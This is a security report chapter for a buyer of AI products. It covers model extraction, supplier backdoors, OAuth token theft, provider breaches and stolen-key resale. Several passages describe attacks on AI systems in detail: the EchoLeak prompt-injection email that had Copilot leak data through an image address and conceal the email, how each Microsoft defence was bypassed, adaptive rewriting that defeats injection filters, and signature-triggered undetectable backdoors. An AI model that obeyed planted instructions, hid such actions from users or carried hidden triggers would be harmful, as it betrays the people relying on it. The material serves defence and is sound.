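### What an installed copy reveals

Skylight took its copy of Cylance apart by hand. *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (Chester, 2026) describes using a language model for the same kind of work. Adam Chester works for SpecterOps, a company that tests clients' defences by attacking them. He gave an OpenAI model intended for security work a tool for analysing compiled programs and a copy of Cortex XDR, a Palo Alto Networks product that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. A short script restarted the model whenever it stopped,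 and the model left notes in shared files for the next run.

The language model recovered seven machine-learning models from the product and built a program to run each separately. It found the thresholds above which the product classifies a file as malicious. It also found keys inside the product that decrypted thousands of detection rules, and Chester confirmed a sample of the rules by triggering the expected alerts. One rule contained an exception that let him perform a normally blocked action without any alert on the machine.

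Chester says his company has done the same to every major product of this type. This is the company's account of its own work, and outsiders cannot check most of it because he withheld the keys and rules. He also points out that on-machine detection is only a fraction of what these products do. They also send activity records to the vendor's servers for further analysis, and an attacker cannot take that part apart on their own computer.

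Models inside phone apps are often easier to get. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun and colleagues (2021) examined 46,753 popular apps and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. Of these, 41% left the model unprotected, so anyone could copy it from the app's files. The researchers still extracted models from 66% of the apps that did protect them, mostly by letting the app decrypt the model and then reading it from memory. Many of the extracted models were commercial products for tasks such as recognising faces or reading bank cards.

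Wherever the attacker owns the machine, encryption protects the weights only while they are stored on the disk, because the product has to decrypt them to use them. Encryption makes extraction more laborious, but Chester's experience suggests that the extra work is now small.

A trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates a computation from the machine's operator, offers more protection. The vendor can make the weights readable only inside the TEE, so that a fraudster who owns the computer cannot copy them or use them to calculate the best change to a claim. But because the product still has to accept claims and return scores, the fraudster can keep testing invented claims, with less information about why each one passed or failed. To stop this private testing, the vendor would have to keep at least part of the scoring on its own servers, and the insurer would then have to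 send claims to the vendor.

Locking the weights away also stops honest buyers from inspecting them, which matters if the buyer has doubts about the supplier.

### Hidden behaviour from a supplier

A dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor more easily than an outsider, because it controls all of training and can edit the weights afterwards.

*BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, showed that a model can pass a customer's tests and still contain a backdoor. The researchers imagined a customer who pays another company to train a model, then tests it on examples the customer has kept back. They trained a road-sign classifier that did well on ordinary signs but classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign if it had a particular sticker on it. The customer's test would not include the sticker, so the model would pass. The backdoor survived when they retrained the model for a different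 set of road signs, as a buyer might, and the sticker reduced the retrained model's accuracy by about 25% on average.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a buyer can have no realistic hope of finding a trigger by running more tests. Their argument uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and everyone else can check the signature but not forge one.

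A malicious vendor starts with an honest model h and delivers a modified one, h*, that works as follows:

- if the input x contains a valid signature, h*(x) is whatever answer the vendor wants;
- otherwise, h*(x) = h(x).

The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so to detect the difference by testing, the insurer would have to forge one. No feasible number of test claims will produce one. The vendor's accomplice, however, can add a valid signature to almost any claim by changing it slightly. Catching one such claim would not help the insurer produce another, because each signature fits only one message.

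The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which nearly all cryptographers believe. The input must also be large enough to hide a signature. A photograph of a damaged car is large enough, but a claim with ten short fields may not be. The result covers only testing from outside, and somebody who could read the model's code might notice a component that checks signatures.

In a separate result, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a backdoor can be hidden even from a buyer who has the model's weights and training data. The result applies to random Fourier features, a training method in which the trainer sets part of the model with random numbers. A dishonest trainer can choose numbers that contain a backdoor but cannot be told apart from random ones. The proof assumes that a mathematical problem related to those behind some modern encryption is hard to solve. The researchers proved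 something similar for one simple type of neural network, but not for the large networks or collections of decision trees that most commercial products use.

The theorem doesn't show that any vendor has planted such a backdoor, or that real ones are undetectable, since an attacker may build one carelessly. A buyer may also be able to weaken a backdoor that it cannot find. Goldwasser and colleagues describe running the model on many slightly altered copies of each input and combining the answers, since the alterations can spoil a signature. This works only if the alterations are large compared with the change that the attacker made. The insurer's cap on automatic payments doesn't depend on the size of that change, because it applies to every claim.

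### Looking for backdoors

Detection has made some progress recently, mainly for people who have the weights. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner for language models that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. The scanner prompts a model to output memorised training text, which may include some of the poisoned examples, and searches that text for possible triggers. It then tests each candidate and looks for unusual patterns inside the model when the candidate is present.

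The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer cannot use it on a closed product. It also works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure software, in different words each time, is harder to find.

An experiment at Anthropic shows how much access can matter. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth, much like a buyer of a closed product, could only send the model questions, and it failed. The experiment was very small, and a concealed aim is not the same as a backdoor with a trigger.

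Buyers therefore have to rely partly on what they can learn about the supplier. A 2022 paper from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, says that assessing a model properly requires deep knowledge of where it came from, what data and methods its makers used to train it, and who had access to it. Vendors rarely publish all of this, and the contract determines whether a customer can demand it or test the product independently.

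### What the vendor can do that the owner cannot

A vendor has advantages of its own. Suppose a gang files two similar whiplash claims at each of twelve insurers. Each insurer sees two unremarkable claims, while a vendor that receives data from all of them sees 24 claims with the same wording. An insurer with its own model would have to learn about the other 22 from its competitors. The vendor can also employ people to study attacks full time, which few insurers could justify for a single classifier.

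A vendor that fixes a flaw can protect every customer at once. Cylance issued its patch three days after Skylight's report, and customers did not have to install anything. An insurer whose own classifier had a similar flaw would get no published warning, because no other company uses the model. It would have to find and diagnose the flaw itself and then retrain the model, probably with a small team that has other work.

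Antivirus vendors may benefit more from this than fraud-detection vendors do. An analyst can often show within hours that a file is malicious, and the vendor can update its product the same day. An insurer may take months to establish that a claim was false, and some false claims are never discovered. By the time a fraud-detection vendor hears about a trick, a gang may have used it on all the vendor's customers.

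The gang can also install the update on its private copy, rerun its old claims and look for new ones that pass. How long this takes depends on how thorough the repair was. McFadden and colleagues tested a thorough repair by training malware detectors on the output of their own attack program. Success rates for two kinds of attack, both with full access to the detector, fell below 17%. The improvement shrank when the attacker could modify malware in ways that the training had not covered. Ordinary retraining on newer malware, which vendors need to do anyway, also weakened the protection unless it included disguised samples.

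When a vendor updates its product often and analyses data from many customers, the vendor's advantages probably outweigh the risk that attackers will buy the product and rehearse against it. Those advantages are much weaker for an offline product that changes once a year, because a gang then has a year to use any weakness it finds.

In either case, the insurer can add a check that nobody can buy, such as a small classifier trained on its own past claims, and send a claim to an investigator if either model flags it. A gang that has practiced on the product for months will not have had this classifier to practice on. The extra check will delay some honest claimants, so the insurer has to decide how many claims its investigators can handle.

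## What does an AI product's access to company accounts add?

A fraud-detection product needs only the claims that the insurer gives it, but many newer AI products need access to company accounts. An assistant that summarises email has to read the mailbox, and a chatbot that answers customers' questions has to look up their records. The buyer grants these permissions when it connects the product to its accounts, and they are an attack surface separate from the model. An attacker can steal the permissions and read the mailbox without using the AI, or trick the AI into misusing them.

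Suppose the insurer buys an assistant for its claims department. The assistant reads the shared claims inbox, looks up policies in the customer database and drafts replies.

### OAuth tokens

Most cloud software uses OAuth, a standard way to give one program limited access to an account on another service. If the insurer gave the assistant's vendor an employee's password instead, the vendor could do anything the employee can. With OAuth, when a claims handler clicks "connect", the email service asks her to log in and shows her the permissions the assistant would get, such as reading or sending mail. If she agrees, the email service issues a token, a string of characters that the vendor's software sends with each later request in place of her password, which the vendor never learns.

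The email service usually accepts a token from anyone who presents it. An access token typically works for a short time, often about an hour. The vendor may also get a refresh token, which lets it obtain new access tokens so the assistant can keep working without asking the handler to log in again. A refresh token can work for months, or until somebody cancels it, and a thief who copies it may also be able to use it to obtain new access tokens.

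Changing the handler's password may not stop the thief, because the token doesn't contain the password. Some services cancel certain tokens when a user changes a password, but others leave them valid. Login codes sent to the handler's phone don't help much either, since the service requires a code when she logs in, not when software presents a token. To be sure of stopping the thief, she or an administrator has to revoke the token, usually from a list of connected apps.

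### The Vercel breach

Vercel runs websites and web applications for other companies. In April 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had entered its internal systems through an AI tool that one employee used. Vercel (2026) and the tool's maker, Context.ai (*Security Update*, 2026), both published accounts of the incident.

In June 2025, Context.ai released an "AI Office Suite" that individuals could sign up for on their own. Its AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, could act in a user's other accounts with the user's permission. According to Context.ai, at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

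In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS systems. Trend Micro, a security company, traces the intrusion to password-stealing malware that infected Context.ai in about February, although neither Context.ai's statement nor Vercel's mentions this. Context.ai hired investigators, notified one customer it believed was affected, and shut down the product. It learned only in April, partly from information Vercel provided, that the intruder had probably also copied some users' OAuth tokens.

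The attacker used one of these tokens to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, the service that holds a company's mail and documents, and took over the employee's account. Neither statement explains how the attacker went from having a token to controlling the whole account. From the Google account, the attacker reached the employee's Vercel account, then Vercel's internal systems, and then the environment variables where Vercel's customers stored their settings.

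Vercel encrypted all of these variables in storage. Customers could also mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevented anyone from reading its value later. Vercel's systems could still decrypt unmarked variables, and the attacker used that ability to read them. Because the marking was the customer's choice, an unmarked variable could hold a database password. Vercel told customers to treat any keys and passwords in unmarked variables as potentially exposed and replace them. It also warned that deleting a Vercel account would not remove the risk, because the stolen passwords would still work elsewhere.

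Vercel has not said how many customers lost data. It first notified a "limited subset" and later found a small number of additional accounts. With help from other companies, it checked the software packages it publishes and found no tampering. According to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*, someone using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters offered the stolen data for sale, but the group denied involvement. Vercel closed the incident in October 2026, nearly six months after disclosing it.

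Most of the affected customers had probably never heard of Context.ai. If the insurer had run its web page for brokers on Vercel, an attacker could have obtained its database password through an AI tool that none of its staff used.

### Tools that nobody bought

Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai. A company usually starts checking a supplier when someone asks to buy something. The security team sends the supplier a questionnaire, and the lawyers write a duty to report breaches into the contract. None of this happens when an employee signs up for a tool on their own. When Context.ai found the intruder in March, it had no contract with Vercel and apparently did not know that Vercel's data was at risk.

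Even a purchasing review of Context.ai might have missed the danger. The company also sold an enterprise product that ran on customers' own systems, and it says the intrusion did not affect that product. A buyer could have reviewed and approved the enterprise product while its staff used the other one.

The more useful control is in the account the tool connects to. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad permissions in the company's Google Workspace. Context.ai has an interest in pointing this out, but the advice that follows is sound. The insurer can require an administrator's approval before any outside app gets access to company mail or files. It can also review the apps staff have already connected and revoke the ones it doesn't recognise. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's app so that other companies could search for it, and warned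 that the app's compromise may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations.

These settings cover only connected accounts. A claims handler can still paste a claimant's medical report into a chatbot through a personal account, and this won't appear in any list of tokens. Staff will probably do this more often if the insurer bans every AI tool.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

A company can also lose data through a tool it bought in the normal way. Drift is Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy those records.

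Google investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thefts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers counted the records in each company's Salesforce account, exported large volumes of them and searched the exported data for passwords and cloud keys. The investigators concluded that the attackers mainly wanted these credentials, which could let them into other systems. On 9 August the attackers also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

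Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations", though the attackers may have taken data from fewer of them. The report doesn't give a number of victims.

McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's alert, reports that Salesloft later confirmed intruders had been in its development platform between March and June 2025 and had stolen the tokens. If the intruders took the tokens during those months, the tokens still worked at least five weeks later. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Larsen and colleagues also advised customers to revoke the tokens and keys of every other service connected to Drift, and listed resetting passwords as a separate step.

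The attackers didn't exploit a flaw in Salesforce, and the investigators' account doesn't suggest that the attackers had to deceive Drift's AI. A purchasing review might well have approved Drift, since Salesloft was an established supplier. The customers could have reduced the damage by giving Drift access to fewer records and keeping passwords out of those records. The insurer could do the same by letting its claims assistant read only open claims and by searching old claim notes for passwords that staff pasted in.

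### EchoLeak

An attacker can use prompt injection to exploit an assistant's permissions against their owner without stealing a token. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs found that they could extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe how it worked.

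Copilot can read any email or file that the employee using it can open. When the employee asks a question, Copilot searches for relevant material and adds it to the prompt. The attacker's email looked like an ordinary business request and contained no malware, but its text included instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot might retrieve the email together with confidential documents and then follow the email's instructions.

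The instructions told Copilot to include an image in its answer and to put confidential details in the image's web address. Programs that display such answers automatically send a request to that address to load the image, so the details reached the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything. The instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

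Microsoft had defences at several points along this path. A filter looked for injected instructions but missed the email, which read like a note to a colleague. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The program blocked images from unapproved websites, but an approved Microsoft service could fetch the attacker's address on the program's behalf.

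Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them. During the four months after Aim Labs reported the flaw, customers did not know about it and so could have done little about it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

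Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a production system, though only researchers are known to have used it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024. The attack using that flaw also began with an email and collected data from the inbox, but the employee had to click a link before the data left.

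Other companies' assistants have had similar flaws. In 2025, researchers showed that a hidden instruction in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an outside website. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the data was sent from the provider's servers. A company that monitored only its own computers might have seen no trace of the transfer.

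### Training the model to resist

Developers try to train models to ignore instructions in other people's documents by rewarding them for obeying their operator rather than retrieved text. Zhou and colleagues explain that nearly all such methods are available only to whoever trains the model. The one exception they found lets a customer fine-tune a model for a single task, so that it never learns to follow instructions in general. The buyer of a finished assistant can't fine-tune the model, so it gets whatever resistance to such instructions the vendor's model has.

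Resistance to prompt injection has improved but remains incomplete. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested seven models in 100 invented scenarios for *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). In one scenario, an assistant books a tutoring session, and text planted in the booking system's reply is meant to make the assistant record false blood-pressure readings. For each attack, sixteen AI agents shared notes and together tried up to 320 versions of the planted text.

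Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, resisting every attempt in 66% of scenarios. Three open-weight models did so in only 1%. Argon was less resistant to a stronger attacker. Within the first 150 attempts, it resisted in 100% of scenarios when weaker Gemini models wrote the attacks, but in 87% when another copy of Argon did.

The researchers had switched off the Gemini models' usual defences and chosen mostly harmless actions as the attacker's goals, so a model that would record a false blood pressure might still refuse to forward a customer database. In a smaller test with Google's defences on, they attacked an older Gemini model in a different set of 80 scenarios and succeeded in 6 of them within 25 attempts.

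Attackers in these experiments also learned the result of each attempt. An outsider who emails the insurer usually doesn't, but can buy the same assistant, connect it to a made-up company's mailbox and test attacks there.

### Filters

A vendor or customer can also put a filter in front of the model. The filter, usually a smaller model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text, blocks anything it classifies as an injection. It requires no change to the main model, and it often looks very effective in tests on known attacks.

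In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested four filters against *adaptive* attackers, who know about a defence and keep changing their attack until it works. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used a language model to rewrite each attack repeatedly, guided by the filter's score for the previous version. Three filters let through more than 90% of the attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 people, who found hundreds of ways past the filters.

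Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously hostile. One was a note about a supposed company policy that anyone who rescheduled a meeting had to delete a certain file. A filter strict enough to block such a note would also block many genuine ones. The insurer's mail would be especially hard to filter, since claimants constantly ask for things. "Please send the full file to my solicitor at this address" may be a legitimate request or an attempt to steal somebody else's file, and it is impossible to tell which from the wording.

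Real attackers rarely see a filter's score, so they would probably succeed less often than the researchers did. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters because they stop unsophisticated attacks and take few resources to run. But an attacker can send many emails and may need only one to succeed.

### Designs that fix the actions in advance

Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, recall that developers solved this by setting the structure of each command before inserting the user's text, so the database could no longer run that text as a command. They did not rely on getting better at recognising hostile text. Language models don't separate commands from other text in this way, but the software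 around them can still control which actions are possible.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on this idea. Suppose an employee tells an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. In one design, the assistant writes a plan before it looks at the calendar. The plan is to read today's entries and then email them to her boss. Ordinary software carries out these two steps and no others. Instructions that an attacker has hidden in a meeting invitation cannot add a step or change the recipient, but they can still change what the email says.

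The table applies the six designs to the insurer's claims assistant.

| Design | How the assistant works | What a hostile letter can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the letter | Nothing through the model |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses the steps before reading the letter | Change the wording of a planned reply |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no tools reads each letter and answers only yes or no | Get the wrong answer about itself |
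| Dual model | One model plans without seeing the letter, and another reads it but cannot act | Supply a false detail, such as a wrong email address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a short program, and software runs it on the letter | Alter the text that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes a broker's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer, since this design guards against hostile requests |

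*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses the dual-model design mathematically and confirms that an injection cannot add an action. But an injection can still do damage by introducing a false detail, or by making the reading model copy confidential notes into a reply that the plan was already going to send.

Some systems prevent this by labelling each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it. The software gives the same label to anything derived from that data, and checks the labels against a policy before sending a reply. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports that one such system, FIDES, stopped every attack in a standard set of tests when it had suitable policies. Labels can still miss indirect leaks. If the assistant sends one of two standard letters depending on what a confidential note contains, the recipient can infer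 something about the note from which letter arrives.

These designs also make assistants less capable. An assistant with a fixed plan cannot carry out a request such as "follow the instructions in this letter", even when the letter is legitimate. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, which combines the dual-model design with labels, completed 77% of its test tasks and used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended assistant, which completed 84%.

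They also warn that researchers have mostly tested these systems on fixed lists of attacks, which is how they tested the filters that adaptive attackers later defeated. In their own experiment, a system called Progent, which checks each action against written rules, reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack adapted to Progent succeeded no more often, at 2.6%. They tried only one kind of adaptive attack on one small model, so this is weak evidence. The stronger argument for these designs is that an attacker who fools the model still has to get past ordinary code, whose checks don't depend on how a request is worded.

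### Limiting a bought assistant

In version C, the insurer can build any of these designs into its application, since they work with an ordinary model API. With a finished assistant, the vendor chooses the design. The insurer can ask which one the vendor uses, but otherwise it has to limit what the assistant can read and do.

EchoLeak worked because Copilot received text from an outsider, could read confidential files, and had a way to send data out. The attack would have failed if any of these had been missing. The insurer can't keep outsiders' text away from its claims assistant, because the assistant's job is to read claimants' letters. But the insurer can limit the assistant's access to the current claim, and turn off web browsing and outside images if the product allows this. A second assistant for the finance department could read confidential accounts but no mail from outside the company.

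An assistant that acts on behalf of an employee can usually open whatever the employee can. If every claims handler can open the personnel files because somebody set up a shared folder carelessly, someone who sends a hostile letter may be able to reach those files through the assistant. Correcting the folder's permissions also protects the files from assistants the insurer connects later.

The insurer can also require a person to approve each outgoing email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded staff may approve unsafe actions. A handler who approves 200 routine replies a day will probably stop reading them. The insurer could instead let the assistant reply automatically to the address already on the policy, and require approval only for replies to any other address.

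## What happens when a provider is breached or a customer's key is stolen?

In version C, anyone who breaks into the provider's storage may find the insurer's claim letters, and sometimes keys to the insurer's own systems. The insurer's API key is also worth stealing, even to a thief with no interest in insurance claims.

### What a provider may hold

A model needs a claim letter only for the few seconds it takes to score it, but the provider may hold much more data than the letter, and for much longer.

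| What the provider may hold | Why it has it | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers in logs | To investigate abuse and faults, or because the customer turned logging on | Read claimants' injuries and bank details |
| Uploaded datasets | To fine-tune or test a model, or to process letters in bulk | Read thousands of past claims in one file |
| Fine-tuned weights | To run the customer's version of the model | Test false claims in private |
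| Account and billing records | To charge the customer | Send the insurer a convincing fake invoice |
| Keys to the customer's systems | To fetch the customer's data or call other services | Enter those systems as if they were the provider |

Customers can easily overlook the keys they give a provider. Suppose the insurer wants the provider to test a new model on last year's letters. Instead of uploading the letters, it gives the provider a key to the storage folder that holds them. The letters stay in the insurer's cloud account, but anyone who steals the key from the provider can read them all.

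Some providers offer *zero data retention*, a promise to discard each request and answer after responding. If the provider keeps this promise, a thief who gets in during November won't find a letter that the insurer sent in March. But the promise normally applies only to inference. The provider has to keep a dataset while training on it and fine-tuned weights while running them, and it still keeps billing records and any keys. Other companies may also have copies. For example, a vendor whose tool forwards the insurer's letters to a provider may store them even though the provider doesn't.

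### The Fireworks breaches

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). It suffered two intrusions in October 2026, and three of its customers, Uber, Cursor and Notion, later traced incidents of their own to Fireworks. The timeline draws on the companies' statements, many of which the security engineer Marc David collected in *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026).

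| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds someone misusing its internal credentials and starts to contain the intrusion |
| 7 October | An intruder uses compromised credentials to read Uber's data |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first bulletin and notifies Uber, which cuts its data connections |
| 23–24 October | Intruders get into a cloud company that hosts Fireworks' research machines, and from there into the machines |
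| 29 October | Cursor's marketplace distributes a tampered extension for about 11 hours |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders reached a small set of data, which it believes is synthetic |
| 3 November | Notion disconnects from Fireworks and deletes its data there |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms that the stolen data includes Notion customers' conversations |
| 9 November | Fireworks publishes a much wider account of what the intruders took |
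| 10 November | Uber files notices with US state attorneys general |
| 13 November | Cursor says its attack began with a key it had given Fireworks |

In its first bulletin, Fireworks said the intruder had read environment variables used in a limited number of customers' evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. Customers had stored API keys and tokens in these variables. At the time, Fireworks had no evidence that the intruder had reached models, datasets or inference traffic.

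A month later, Fireworks said that the intruders had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and the weights of unfinished models. Fireworks said it did not store payment card numbers. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg story, reports that the later intrusion reached tens of thousands of files. Fireworks detected that intrusion on the day it happened, but it has not explained how anyone got its internal credentials.

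A customer that relied on the October bulletin would have concluded that its datasets were safe. Investigators often need weeks to work out what an intruder copied, so an early statement that there is "no evidence" of theft may only mean they haven't found any yet. If the insurer received such a notice, it should immediately replace every key the provider holds, including those the notice doesn't mention.

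Zero data retention did not prevent these losses, because the intruders took things it didn't cover. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the November bulletin, reports that Fireworks applied zero data retention by default to its inference service and some other tools, and found no evidence that prompts or answers were stolen from them. Fireworks afterwards suspended bulk inference and stopped customers from uploading or downloading training datasets themselves.

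### What Uber, Cursor and Notion lost

Uber lost personal data about its drivers. Some news reports say the data was held inside Fireworks or in Uber's account there, but David, citing Uber's notice filed in Iowa, describes a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks to use. The intruder got in with Fireworks' valid credentials. The difference matters because a customer that builds the environment can decide which files the supplier may read and keep its own record of who read them.

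In *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup*, Gil counts at least 7,870 affected people in three states. The Russian business site Инк puts the total at almost 150,000 drivers and says the data included names, addresses, dates of birth and driving licence numbers. Uber said it had found no misuse of the data.

Uber's alerts did not fire, probably because the intruder's requests looked normal. They came with Fireworks' credentials, and Fireworks had permission to read the files. An alert for failed logins or unknown accounts would not have caught this. Uber would have needed an alert that compared Fireworks' activity with its usual pattern, such as how many files it read and from which network addresses.

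David recommends restricting each key to the supplier's network. The owner's storage service would then reject a stolen key used from anywhere else. It would still accept requests from an intruder working inside the supplier's machines, so the owner also needs to limit how much any one key can read.

Cursor, a coding tool owned by SpaceX, had given Fireworks a key to a storage folder. The folder contained traces, which are step-by-step records of what Cursor's coding agents had done. Some passwords and keys remained in these records. The attacker used credentials from the traces to publish a tampered version of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in Cursor's marketplace.

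A tampered Claude Code extension affected up to 5,000 Cursor users, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. The extension tried to give the attacker remote access to each developer's computer. Cursor said an important step would have failed on most machines because it required administrator rights. The extension also sent the attacker the names of settings that appeared to hold passwords or keys, though not their values, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). The attacker could use these names to choose which computers to search first.

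Most of those developers had no dealings with Fireworks. The attacker reached them by using one stolen credential to find the next. Cursor could have stopped this by deleting the credentials from its traces before Fireworks could read them.

Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, lost conversations between its customers' staff and its AI assistant. According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*, Notion used Fireworks to generate answers with open-weight models and to sort users' questions by topic for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their staff use the assistant. The stolen conversations were connected with Insights.

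Notion said the theft affected fewer than 1% of its workspaces and that most of the stolen conversations did not identify the writer or the company. But even an anonymous conversation contains whatever the person typed, which can include a password. Notion searched affected users' messages for keys to its own API and cancelled those it found. It could not cancel customers' database passwords or keys issued by other companies, so it told customers to replace those themselves.

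Notion says its contract barred Fireworks from keeping its data. Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) points out that Notion's advisory does not explain why Fireworks stored the conversations anyway. Fireworks at first took them for synthetic test data, which suggests they were in a testing or training dataset and had not come from the inference logs. If so, both companies' statements could be accurate about inference, but this is a guess.

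Notion's customers had little chance of discovering the problem beforehand. Notion told them on its security page that independent auditors had certified its AI features under two common security standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and that it required its suppliers to meet equivalent standards. Customers would probably not have learned from such audits that Fireworks was storing their conversations.

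David notes that no public statement confirms that a single break-in caused all three cases. The theft from Uber came the day after Fireworks discovered the first intrusion. In their statements, the companies do not specify which intrusion exposed Cursor's key or Notion's conversations.

### When a provider's own supplier leaks

Sometimes the stolen data seems almost worthless. In 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an incident at Mixpanel, an analytics company it used, had exposed details of OpenAI's API users, including names, email addresses and account metadata such as user IDs, none of which lets anyone log in.

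The leaked details identify people who probably have access to valuable API keys. A criminal could write to the insurer's developer by name, quote the correct user ID, and ask the developer to "confirm" the key because of a billing fault. OpenAI warned customers to expect convincing messages like this and said that it never asks for passwords, API keys or verification codes by email, text or chat. The insurer could not have prevented the leak, since OpenAI had chosen Mixpanel, but it can teach its developers never to send a key to anyone who asks for it.

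### How criminals make money from stolen keys

Fireworks believes the group behind its breaches wanted access to language models to resell. Drivers' licences and Notion conversations may have been a by-product. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Google's incident-response company Mandiant, describes how this resale trade works.

Some criminals obtain access to models by searching public code for API keys, breaking into cloud accounts, or finding model servers that anyone can reach. Others run services that Google calls "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen keys and sell access to subscribers. The mixer forwards each subscriber's prompts using a victim's key, and if the victim cancels that key, the mixer can switch to another.

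Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that one mixer, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250. Google thinks Jet Night can profit at that price only because it doesn't pay for the models.

The victims' losses are much larger than the criminals' income from any one subscriber. Mandiant investigated incidents in which fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day, and some organisations' total charges reached $1 million. One supplier of keys to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports another case, in which a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) made millions of calls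 in about a day before the victim revoked the credentials.

Thieves may wait days before using a stolen key heavily. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) summarises what the cloud-security company Wiz found when it followed two stolen keys. Someone tested each key with a single request within 30 minutes of the theft. The first key then received between 14 and 120 calls a day, probably to check that it still worked. On the fourth day, someone made about 800,000 calls with it in 30 hours. The second key, which had some restrictions, appeared in what looked like a reseller's pool after seven days. It received 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded.

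The two victims therefore had several days in which replacing the key would have prevented nearly all the cost. Either could have acted in time if it had noticed one request from an unfamiliar home internet address. An alert based on spending would have missed this request because it cost almost nothing. The insurer's requests should all come from its own servers, so it can investigate any that don't, or have the provider reject them if the service allows it.

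Some attackers can also create new keys. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google's account of an attacker who repeatedly created and deleted temporary accounts inside a victim's cloud account to get around usage limits, while checking the victim's bill. This required wider access than an ordinary API key provides. The insurer's claims software needs permission to call one model, but it shouldn't be able to create keys, turn on other models or raise a spending limit.

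### How long inputs and forced output raise the bill

Providers usually charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. If the prices per million tokens are p_in and p_out, a request costs

(input tokens × p_in + output tokens × p_out) ÷ 1,000,000

The number of requests alone is a poor guide to the cost. In the Jet Night case, the victim paid nearly $2 per call. Wiz estimated that its two cases together cost over $100,000 at list prices, or roughly six cents per successful call. The difference probably comes from the models used and the length of the requests.

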